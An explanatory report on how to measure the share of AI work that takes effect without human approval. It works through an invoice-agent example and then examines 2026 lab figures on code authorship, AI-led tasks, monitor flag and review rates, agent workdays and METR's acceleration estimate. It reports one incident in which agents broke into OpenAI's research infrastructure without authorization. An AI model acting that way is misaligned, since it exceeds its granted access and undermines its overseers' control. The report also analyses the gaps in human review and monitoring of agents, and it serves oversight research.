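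It helps to use weights that people set for another purpose. Criminologists who weight crimes by harm, for example, often use the prison terms in official sentencing guidelines. Most companies have something comparable in their signing limits. If a clerk may approve up to €2,000, a manager up to €25,000 and only the finance director anything above that, the limits show how seriously the company took each payment before it had an agent. They are only a rough guide, since a company may have set them for convenience.

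Wherever the weights come from, the company should fix them before calculating the share and publish them with the unweighted figure. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a fall from 31% to 10% came from more approvals or from a new weight.

Another option is to leave the actions unweighted and report the most serious ones separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that AI companies track AI's part in high-stakes decisions separately from a list of the actions AI may take at each level of human approval, including no approval. Pistillo and colleagues propose that the companies list the decisions they reserve for people and describe any case in which an agent made one.

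For the invoice agent, such a line might cover all payments above €25,000. All ten of these payments were in group D and went out under the standing rule. If batch approval counts as approval but standing rules don't, 1% of the company's tasks were autonomous, but so were 100% of its largest payments. A separate line shows this more clearly than any weighted average would.

### When approvals fail the test

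The calculations so far rest on the assumption that people read what they approved. Suppose a check of the review times shows that the clerk approved 40% of the actions in group A without reading them. Those 1,200 approvals no longer count. If only per-action approval counts, the autonomous share of actions then rises from 90% to 94%, which is (27,000 + 1,200) / 30,000.

The effect on tasks depends on where the unread approvals fall. If the clerk approved every action on 240 invoices without reading, 640 of the 1,000 tasks are autonomous. If the clerk instead read three actions on each invoice and approved two without reading them, every A task contains an action without a meaningful approval. All 1,000 tasks are then autonomous under a rule that requires a meaningful approval for every action in a task. The company can avoid this wide range by deciding in advance which approvals a task needs,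 such as the one for the payment.

A failed batch approval has a large effect because it covers so many actions. If all three fail, the shares rise from 40% of actions and 1% of tasks back to 70% and 10%, as if the manager had never approved anything. One failed batch raises them to 50% and 4%. One batch therefore affects the share of actions as much as all 3,000 of the clerk's approvals in group A. Group A has more effect on the share of tasks because it contains 600 tasks, compared with 90 in the three batches. The company should therefore decide which share to report before choosing which approvals to test first. Batch approvals are harder to test than single ones. A manager who approves a list without opening it will miss every error planted in it, so thirty planted errors in one batch don't count as thirty independent tests.

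If standing rules count as approval but batch approvals do not, the autonomous share is 30% of actions (9,000 / 30,000) and 9% of tasks. The C invoices that a manager approved with little scrutiny count as autonomous, while the D invoices that no person saw do not. This is defensible if the rule is sound, but readers are likely to misunderstand the figure unless the company reports the D invoices separately.

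### Actions per approval

The autonomous share doesn't show how much each approval covers. The simplest way to measure that is to divide the number of actions by the number of approvals. The log contains 3,000 approvals in group A, 300 in B and 3 in C. The standing rule counts as one more, since a person approved the rule itself. The total is 3,304 approvals for 30,000 actions, or about 9 actions per approval.

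| Group | Approvals | Actions per approval | Money per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 1 | €200 |
| B | 300 | 20 | €2,000 |
| C | 3 | 3,000 | €150,000 |
| D | 1 | 12,000 | €350,000 |
| All | 3,304 | 9 | €605 |

The average of 9 doesn't describe any of the four groups. Group A accounts for 91% of the approvals but only 10% of the actions, while 70% of the actions shared their approval with at least 2,999 others. A company that publishes the ratio should therefore break it down by form of authorization.

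The ratio can reveal changes that the autonomous share misses. Suppose the clerk stops approving each action on the A invoices and instead signs off each invoice as a whole. If task sign-off counts as approval, the autonomous share stays at 70%, but the number of approvals falls from 3,304 to 904 and the ratio rises from 9 to 33. People are now approving the same work in much larger pieces, which is worth knowing even if it is sensible for €1,000 invoices.

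Published ratios usually don't count approvals. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of one software project built with AI agents, reports 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 autonomous agent turns, or about six turns per prompt. A prompt may start new work, correct old work or answer a question, so this ratio measures how often a person gave direction. The number of approvals could have been much higher or lower than the number of prompts.

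*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) analyzed 200,000 transcripts of the company's own staff using Claude Code. It reports that Claude went from about 10 actions without human input in February 2025 to about 20 in August. These figures are rounded from 9.8 and 21.2, the averages of the longest run of tool calls in each transcript. A transcript with runs of 2, 3 and 21 calls would count as 21, although its mean run is under 9. The longest run is a good measure of how far the agent gets before anyone steps in, but it can double while most runs stay the same length.

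An average also doesn't show where people step in. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the call an agent makes when it finishes a plan made up 0.1% of about two million tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of the interruptions by users. Users were often redirecting the work before the agent changed any code. A ratio that counts all calls equally gives almost no weight to the point where these users had the most influence.

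The ratio can also rise without any change in human behavior. If D invoices doubled next month, the agent would take 42,000 actions under the same 3,304 approvals, and the ratio would rise from 9 to nearly 13. Pistillo and colleagues expect such inflation to affect any comparison of human and AI quantities inside AI companies, because agents produce so much so quickly. Reporting the 12,000 actions under the standing rule separately limits the problem, because the ratio for the other three groups (18,000 actions over 3,303 approvals, or about 5) would stay the same.

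## Checking published figures: how much of AI research is done by AI

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. The figures count different things, so they can all be true even though they seem to conflict. Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 90% of the code it merges but "leads" only 26% of its AI research and development. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Most of these figures have little to do with who approved the work.

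### Code that Claude wrote

According to Anthropic's reporting, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, Claude had authored over 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase, the shared body of code that its systems run on, as of November 2026. The figure counts only merged code, so it leaves out code that reviewers rejected, scripts that nobody merged and any research work that isn't code, such as choosing the next experiment.

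Authorship doesn't show who approved a change. Claude's share is over 90% whether an engineer reads every line before merging it or Claude merges its own code without human review. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which suggests that people are still reviewing code. But Pistillo and colleagues cite a warning from within the industry that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

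Another published figure is an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. People evidently still hold up much of the work, but a waiting session may need an approval, an answer or a new task. The estimate also counts time when an engineer is away, such as at lunch, so it doesn't measure how much people decide.

### What "leads" means

The scale behind the 26% comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by the research group Epoch AI for tracking the automation of AI research. Epoch AI divided the work of an AI company into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate) and more than sixty tasks, then rated each task from 0 to 5.

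| Level | AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing | Does the work |
| 1: Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Does the work as before |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
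| 4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the outputs |
| 5: Autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Has little or no involvement |

Level 4 includes human approval by definition, so if the ratings are right, a person approved the output of every task that Claude led. The autonomous share of those tasks is zero if signing off on the whole task counts as approval, but nearly all of the individual actions may be autonomous if only approval of each action counts.

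The definition doesn't specify when the approval has to come. An agent that leads an experiment might use a week of expensive computing time before anyone sees a result, and approving the result afterward doesn't mean that anyone approved the spending. The scale also has no level for some tasks that nobody checks. Suppose a person gives Claude a high-level request and corrects it twice along the way, but no one approves the output. The task doesn't fit level 4, which requires approval, or level 5, which allows only "little or no" human involvement. A rater who chooses level 4 would record an approval that never happened.

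Anthropic reports that over 90% of its AI research and development is at level 3 or above, that Claude leads 26%, and that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. Subtracting 26% from 90% leaves at least 64% at level 3, where people still make the decisions and Claude does large parts of the execution.

A task can reach level 4 on the scale without containing any high-level decision, such as one about safety assessments or deployment, so the rise in the 26% figure can't show that companies increasingly hand such decisions to agents. Pistillo and colleagues interpret the rise that way in their summary, but later in the same report they describe decision-making as the part that companies have handed over least, and say that humans still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

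### How Anthropic calculated the 26%

For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude made the ratings.

With that many tasks, the margin of error on 26% would be only about 0.7 percentage points if the sample were random and every task had the same weight. Estimates for individual categories are much less certain. Even if all 542 categories were at the finest level, they would average only 28 tasks each. If Claude led 7 of the 28 tasks in a category, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 43%.

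A bigger concern is that Claude rated its own work, on a scale that Epoch AI itself calls quite subjective. Most of the work is at level 3, just below the level that counts as led by Claude. If Claude rated a tenth of the level 3 work one level too low, the share it led would be about 32%. If it rated a quarter of the level 4 work one level too high, the share would be under 20%. Errors of that size wouldn't explain the rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but they could easily account for a few percentage points.

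The result also depends on how much each task weighs. Suppose a small lab has 100 tasks of three kinds:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Led by AI | Hours a person would need for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 60 | 24 | 1 |
| Running experiments | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Choosing research directions | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The claim that AI leads "26% of the work" has no definite meaning until the weights are known. AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks, but only 32 of the 280 hours of work, or 11%. If the three kinds of task have equal weight, the share is the average of 40%, 7% and 0%, which is 16%. A lab whose agents led the longest tasks would have a higher share by hours than by tasks.

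The denominator can also grow. Suppose people led 100 tasks in February and still lead the same 100 in August. If they now also give agents 35 small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, AI leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, without having taken over any of the original 100. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, including a project in which agents designed every experiment and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction. But measuring how much human work AI has taken over requires following a fixed set of tasks.

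The statement that no measured subset is fully autonomous is also weaker than it sounds, because a group of tasks that falls short of level 5 as a whole could still contain single tasks that no human was involved in. Pistillo and colleagues point to a related problem with lines of research. If a lab has ten lines of ten tasks each, 26 AI-led tasks could be spread over all ten lines, or they could fill two lines completely. The lab's overall share would be the same, but in the second case AI would already be leading every step of two research programs, from the choice of experiment to the analysis.

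### A billion decisions, fifty transcripts

According to the same Anthropic report, the company's internal agents made over a billion decisions in August, and an automated monitor blocked about 1 in 47,000 of them, or at least 21,000. The monitoring system escalated about 50 transcripts a week to people, so they saw very little of this activity through it.

Pistillo and colleagues used these reports to estimate what share of agent activity people review. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, so they worked backward from the flags. The company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, at a rate of one to two in every thousand. If *F* is the number of flags, *r* the rate of flagging and *H* the number of transcripts that people review, then

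total transcripts = *F* / *r*, and share reviewed = *H* × *r* / *F*.

If *r* is one in a thousand, there are 100 million transcripts a week, and people review 0.00005% of them. If *r* is two in a thousand, there are 50 million, and people review 0.0001%, or one in a million. Even among the transcripts the monitors flagged, people reviewed only about one in 2,000, after automated filtering and AI-written summaries had narrowed the selection.

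The figure of "less than 0.01%" in the report's summary is deliberately cautious and also has to cover OpenAI. OpenAI's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding transcripts went to people for review. The upper end of that range is at least 100 times the estimate for Anthropic.

Several assumptions go into the calculation:

- The number of flags and the rate of flagging describe the same monitor over the same period.
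- Activity on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, the only one that the figures cover, is typical of the rest.
- Every transcript counts equally, whether the agent took three actions or three thousand.
- Only review through the monitoring system counts. An engineer who reads an agent's work before using it does not.

The first assumption is hard to confirm, and a rough check suggests that the company's counts may not be safe to combine. At 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, August would have had about 220 million to 440 million. A billion decisions would be about two to five per transcript, while a typical Claude Code session contains around forty actions. Either these transcripts are much shorter than sessions, or the two counts cover different activity. Dividing 50 transcripts by a billion decisions would therefore produce a meaningless number. Even if the estimate is wrong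 by a factor of ten, though, people would still be reviewing a tiny fraction.

The last assumption matters most for a measure of autonomy, because the reviews happen after the agent has acted. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript. If the company hired enough people to read every transcript the following morning, human review would rise to 100%, but the autonomous share wouldn't change.

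People may have approved an agent's actions even if the safety team never reviewed the transcript, so a review rate of 0.0001% doesn't mean that 99.9999% of the activity went unapproved. Suppose an engineer has an agent write 100 code changes, then reads and merges each one. The monitor flags nothing, so no one on the safety team opens a transcript. The review rate is zero, but a person approved every change before it took effect. We can't work out from the monitoring figures how many such approvals took place, whether at permission prompts or before merging.

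The blocking rate of 1 in 47,000 doesn't help with this either. Every decision the monitor let through had at most automated approval, unless a person also approved it. A low rate can mean that the agents rarely tried anything harmful or that the monitor rarely detected it when they did.

### Google DeepMind's 88%

Google DeepMind's figure appears to contradict Anthropic's. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

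The first of those statements counts lines of code, and the second counts changes. Suppose the lab makes 100 changes of 100 lines each. In 12 of them, the agent finishes the code without help. In another 44, an engineer tells the agent that its first draft solves the wrong problem, and the agent rewrites it. In the last 44, the engineer rewrites ten lines of each change by hand. AI has written 9,560 of the 10,000 lines, so the lab could report either that AI wrote 96% of its code or that 88% of its changes needed a person.

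Both numbers also omit whether an engineer approved the change. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers had to approve this code. If DeepMind's changes all required approval too, engineers approved even the 12% that needed no steering, and none of the changes was autonomous. But an engineer can steer an agent early on and then let the change through without reading it. The autonomous share could therefore be lower or higher than 12%.

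DeepMind's statements about the effect of this AI work are harder to reconcile. In October, it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. On November 29, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. In the article, that term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can fall at level 2 or 3 on Epoch AI's scale, so the interview is consistent with the 88%. But it seems to conflict with the October finding on speed, unless something changed in those few weeks.

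### OpenAI's agent workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares how long agents run with how long people work. Before June, agents in the company's research organization ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, the organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio was 5.7 by November.

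An agent workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the count includes sub-agents and agents working in parallel, so 3.1 agent workdays are 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. For human workdays, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its measures of agent use cover most but not all of the tools these employees use.

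The ratio of 5.7 agent workdays to every human one can't be converted into the share of work done by agents. Agents account for 5.7 of every 6.7 workdays, or 85%, but an hour of running time has no fixed relation to an hour of human work, since an agent may finish a day's work in that hour or spend it on a dead end. The ratio also doesn't measure human approval, because a researcher who keeps six agents busy all day adds six agent workdays whether they approve every command or none.

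A single project can also add a huge amount of agent time. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 eight-hour workdays, in under four days. One person could have authorized the run with a single decision.

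OpenAI's other figures come closer to measuring how independently its agents work. An automated classifier checked what happened when researchers gave agents tasks. In the six months to July, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

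These two headline results use different denominators as well as different task lengths. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 70, including 46 without help. They complete 46% of all tasks alone, but 66% of the successful ones. The July figure is a share of successful tasks, so it leaves out tasks that failed despite human help. Work completed without help may also still need approval, because a researcher may decide whether to use the result.

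OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produce into Epoch AI's categories and measured each category in tokens, the word fragments that models process. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. That fits the company's account of people setting the direction, but token counts are a poor measure of who makes the decisions. An agent might write 100,000 tokens of code to carry out an experiment and 50 to recommend running it, so planning could be a tiny share of the tokens even if agents made most of the lab's plans.

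The most useful part of the post for measuring authority is its description of who makes the important decisions. According to OpenAI, its staff choose what to research and which findings deserve more work, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". The description doesn't show how often staff depart from an agent's recommendations. This matters because someone who always accepts them isn't using the authority they have.

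The evidence is better for one item on the list, the decision to pause. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. People were able to stop the agents. The incident also shows that a list of reserved decisions doesn't guarantee that agents stay within their authority, since nobody had authorized them to break into the infrastructure.

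### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All the figures so far rest on the companies' own data. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

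METR asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and didn't try to reproduce the 26%. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

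This provides a rough test of what the other figures can mean. Amdahl's Law, a formula from computing, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. If writing 90% of the code meant doing 90% of the research, Anthropic would be moving ten times as fast. With *s* at 26%, it would be moving 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate is between the two. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to an *s* of 42%.

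The 42% shouldn't be taken as a better estimate of AI's share, because progress also depends on computing power, AI's work isn't instant, and assistance at level 3 saves time without counting toward the 26%. But the calculation makes it very unlikely that "over 90% of the code" means anything close to 90% of the research. It also shows why the 26% isn't necessarily exaggerated, even though Claude rated its own work.

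METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. All the benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, so the result may not carry over to messier work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

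Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Pistillo and colleagues say that the assessment was also going to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that this part was dropped midway.

METR's finding agrees with Anthropic's on how people and AI divide the work. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, not from AI contributing fully autonomously. That supports the claim that no measured part of the work is at level 5. The finding doesn't test whether people at level 4 read the outputs they approve, because a lab would improve its models at the same rate either way.

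In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If a company bases such a threshold on how much AI accelerates research, crossing it is not evidence that people have stopped making the decisions, because research can speed up while they still make all of them.

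### Which figures measure authority

The table sets out what each figure counts. "Approval" means an approval by a person before the work takes effect.

| Figure | Unit and denominator | Who rated or counted | Approval the figure accounts for | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: over 90% of code | Code, out of all merged code | Anthropic | None | Rejected code and work other than code |
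| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% | Tasks, out of a sample of AI research work | Claude | Approval of outputs, but with no fixed timing | Whether people really reviewed the outputs |
| Anthropic: no subset fully autonomous | Groups of tasks in the same sample | Claude | None directly | Single tasks and whole lines of research |
| Anthropic: 1 in 47,000 blocked | Agent decisions in August | An automated monitor | None | Approvals and refusals by people |
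| Apollo Research: at most 0.0001% reviewed | Transcripts on one internal platform | Pistillo and colleagues, from Anthropic's counts | None, since the reviews come afterward | Permission prompts and code review |
| Google DeepMind: 88% needed a person | Code changes | Google DeepMind | None | Who approved the finished change |
| OpenAI: 5.7 agent workdays | Running time, per human workday | OpenAI | None | What the agents achieved, and some of their use |
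| OpenAI: people decide on scaling, pausing and deployment | Kinds of decision, without a count | OpenAI | Decisions by people on each of these | How often people disagree with the agents |
| METR: about twice the pace | Growth of a capability index, compared with earlier growth | METR | None | Work without clear right answers |

Anthropic's code share and OpenAI's agent workdays measure volume. Both will keep rising as agents get cheaper, regardless of what people approve. DeepMind's 88% measures how much direction the agents need, which is closer to autonomy than to authority. The figures on blocked decisions and reviewed transcripts describe supervision. METR's estimate describes how all this work affects the pace of progress.

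Only two of the nine concern authority. OpenAI's list addresses it directly, but states policy and doesn't count decisions. Anthropic's 26% addresses it indirectly, because its definition includes approval by a person, and its accuracy depends on how well Claude can tell whether that approval took place. Neither supports a claim that AI runs a quarter of Anthropic's research or that people are firmly in charge of OpenAI's.

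Measuring authority would require counting consequential decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, and recording who made each one. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of certain decisions but hasn't specified which. Consequential decisions are so few that they barely affect any of the volume figures. If agents wrote all of a lab's code but its staff chose every training run, the lab would look completely automated by share of code. A lab where people wrote all the code but a model chose the training runs would not look automated at all, even though AI would have far more authority there.

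## Comparing figures over time and between organizations

The autonomous share of actions can change even if the agent gets no new authority and the clerk and the manager approve the same things as before. In the original invoice log, with batch approval accepted, the ten freight bills handled under the standing rule accounted for 12,000 of 30,000 actions, or 40%. If those bills list twice as many deliveries next month, the agent will take 2,400 actions on each instead of 1,200, and the share will rise to 24,000 of 42,000, or 57%. The autonomous share of tasks will stay at 1%.

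A fall in the share can also mislead. If a better model needed only 600 actions per freight bill, the share would fall to 6,000 / 24,000, or 25%, which a reader could easily mistake for tighter control.

### Separating the work from the permissions

To find out how much of a change comes from permissions, an analyst can divide the work into groups, such as the four types of invoice. Let *w* be a group's share of all actions, and *u* the fraction of the group's actions that took effect without an accepted approval. The autonomous share is the sum of *w* × *u* over the groups. With primes marking the later month, the change in the share is

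Σ *w*(*u*′ − *u*) + Σ (*w*′ − *w*)*u*′.

The first sum is the effect of changed permissions, and the second is the effect of a changed mix of work. When only the freight bills grow, every *u* stays the same, so the first sum is zero and the mix accounts for all 17 points.

Suppose the company also moves the 300 B tasks from the clerk's sign-off to the standing rule. The share rises to 30,000 / 42,000, or 71%, 31 points higher than in the first month. Using the first month's weights for the permissions, permissions account for 20 of those points and the mix for 11. Using the later month's weights instead gives 14 and 17. Both splits are correct, so the company has to pick one and keep to it. The first month's weights suit a long series better, because they work like the fixed basket of goods in a price index.

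### New users, new defaults and new tasks

Changes in who uses a product can also shift the average. Suppose new users turn on full automatic approval in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%, roughly as in Claude Code. With 1,000 sessions from each group, the average is 30%. If the number of sessions from new users then tripled, the average would fall to 25%, although nobody had become more cautious. Anthropic suspects that an influx of users helped shorten Claude Code's longest turns after mid-January 2026. People returning from the holidays may also have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

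Following the same accounts over time would avoid this problem. Comparing accounts by experience, as Anthropic did, only partly avoids it. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and it published the results on February 18, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged at least about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

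Anthropic also reports that human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company concludes that users are granting Claude more autonomy. But interventions per session would also fall if sessions got shorter or the model needed less correction, even with staff watching it just as closely and allowing it to do the same things.

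A changed default is different because it does alter what agents may do, but it doesn't mean that users want something different. Suppose 60% of users keep the default, and the rest split evenly between approving each action and automatic approval. If the default is to approve each action, 20% of users have automatic approval. If the company reverses the default, 80% do. Reporting how many people chose their own setting would show that users' preferences hadn't changed.

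Redefining tasks can change the autonomous share of tasks in the invoice figures. If the company starts counting each freight bill as 12 tasks of 100 actions, 120 of its 1,110 tasks are autonomous. That share rises from 1% to 11%, while the autonomous share of actions stays at 40%. When a definition changes, the company should calculate at least one month's figures both ways and publish both results.

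Definitions differ even more between companies. Chan and colleagues note that one company may count a quick glance as human review while another counts only a detailed audit. They also note that researchers answering staff surveys may stop reporting AI's help with a task once they no longer think of the task as part of their job. AI's reported contribution could therefore shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

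### Figures that flatter

Anyone who publishes a figure can choose the unit that suits them. With the invoice log, a company worried about regulators would report the 1% of tasks, while a company selling agents would report the 90% of actions. Chan and colleagues warn that AI companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Researchers may also have reputational reasons to play down how much AI contributed to a decision.

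A company can lower the figure even more easily by having people approve actions without checking them. A clerk who spent two seconds approving each of the ten freight bills would cut the autonomous share of actions from 40% to zero in 20 seconds. Properly checking the same 12,000 actions at ten seconds each would take 33 hours. A target for the autonomous share therefore rewards unchecked approvals unless the company must also publish how many planted errors its approvers catch.

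### Slow spread or fast handover?

Some people want these figures to help settle a dispute about how quickly AI will take over work and decisions. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people and organizations keeping control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

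Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, has since added the condition that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they also expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit the effects on society. They plan to measure both the spread of AI and progress toward self-improvement.

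Pistillo and colleagues expect a much faster change inside the leading AI companies. They consider the handover complete when agents develop their own successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorization. They expect this to happen between 2027 and 2028, citing the companies' own expectations.

The two sides disagree most sharply about competition. Narayanan and Kapoor think markets will mostly favor control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They accept that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but expect the added risk to hold them back. Pistillo and colleagues think competition drives the handover to AI. Once agents do most of the work, the remaining human steps cause most of the delay, so each one becomes harder to justify keeping. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who is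 harmed by the errors and how soon. A company that loses customers after a bad payment has a reason to keep checking, but a lab has much less reason if its mistake would surface two models later or harm mainly outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies have often neglected safety when others bore the harm, and they want regulation to correct that.

Both predictions could also come true for different organizations. A few AI companies might hand over their research to AI by 2028 while hospitals and accounting firms take decades to change. Figures from AI companies are therefore a poor guide to the wider economy, and vice versa.

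The table lists patterns that would help to tell the two views apart.

| Measure | Would count for slow spread under human control | Would count for fast handover | Would count for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential decisions at AI companies | After 2028, people still make them and refuse most planted bad proposals | Agents make them, or people approve nearly every planted bad proposal | A longer list of decisions reserved for people |
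| Lines of research | A person chooses the questions in every line | Some lines run from question to conclusion without a person | AI leads more tasks, but people still lead some in every line |
| Staff time | People spend more of it specifying and checking AI work, and still catch errors | Checking time and catch rates both fall while agents do more | People spend more time checking, but nobody tests what they catch |
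| Organizations outside the AI industry | Autonomous shares rise over many years, and last where errors cost most | Shares rise within a year or two in most fields, including those where errors cost most | More organizations buy agents |

A fall in per-action approval would also not favor one view over the other, though people often cite it as evidence of a handover. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such a fall too, because they think requiring approval of every action usually either turns the approver into a rubber stamp or makes the system lose out to a less safe competitor. They expect people to keep control by other means, such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Growth in agents' running time or in the share of code they write doesn't favor either view, since both predict it.

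Slow change is weaker evidence for the first view than it looks. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for concluding from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. Effects could be gradual at first and then speed up. Chan and colleagues describe how this could happen in AI research when one human activity, such as setting the research direction, holds up an otherwise automated process. Automating that activity could greatly accelerate progress but barely change the metrics. Under Amdahl's Law, if AI does its share of the work instantly and that share rises from 97% to 99%, the whole process becomes three times as fast, but a chart of AI's share would rise by only two percentage points.

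### Two proposals for reporting

Each AI company currently chooses which figures to publish, so two groups have proposed what companies should report. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026, covering how much of AI research is automated, how fast AI is progressing and whether human oversight is keeping up. Pistillo and colleagues proposed a narrower scheme in November that distinguishes between handing over work, review and decisions to AI. They consider the handover of work nearly complete, so they focus on measuring the handover of review and decisions.

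Chan and colleagues' best proposal for measuring authority is a survey that companies would attach to each high-stakes decision, such as starting a training run. Staff would record whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. This could reveal influence that doesn't appear in an approval record, such as an agent offering only the options it favors. But the survey relies on staff noticing that influence, and few participants in the data analysis trial mentioned it.

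Pistillo and colleagues rely less on what people remember. Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, report any breaches, and plant bad proposals for those decisions to measure how often people override them. The list might include launching a large training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes choosing which experiment to run next, but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

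The November scheme also covers what agents can do without asking, especially how much computing power they can use on experiments they choose themselves. This is useful because a company could reserve "large training runs" for people and still let agents use just as much computing power on thousands of small ones.

Pistillo and colleagues would measure the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. They expect these times to grow when many flags arrive at once. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing about 50 transcripts a week, as they do at Anthropic, clearing the backlog would take about 100 weeks. A company would presumably review faster in an emergency, but nobody has shown how much faster. Flags that agents resolve without a person would be listed separately, so that a company couldn't shorten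 its review times by leaving people out.

Chan and colleagues propose a check on human review that the later scheme lacks. Companies would take random samples of AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and record which items people had reviewed, how closely, and what defects turned up later. This would test review on the agents' real mistakes, whereas planted errors cover only the mistakes that testers think of. Comparing defect rates in reviewed and unreviewed work could mislead, because companies probably review the riskiest work most closely. If 3% of reviewed code changes and 1% of unreviewed ones had defects, review could still be working well. A company could find out whether it is by choosing at random which of its low-risk changes people review.

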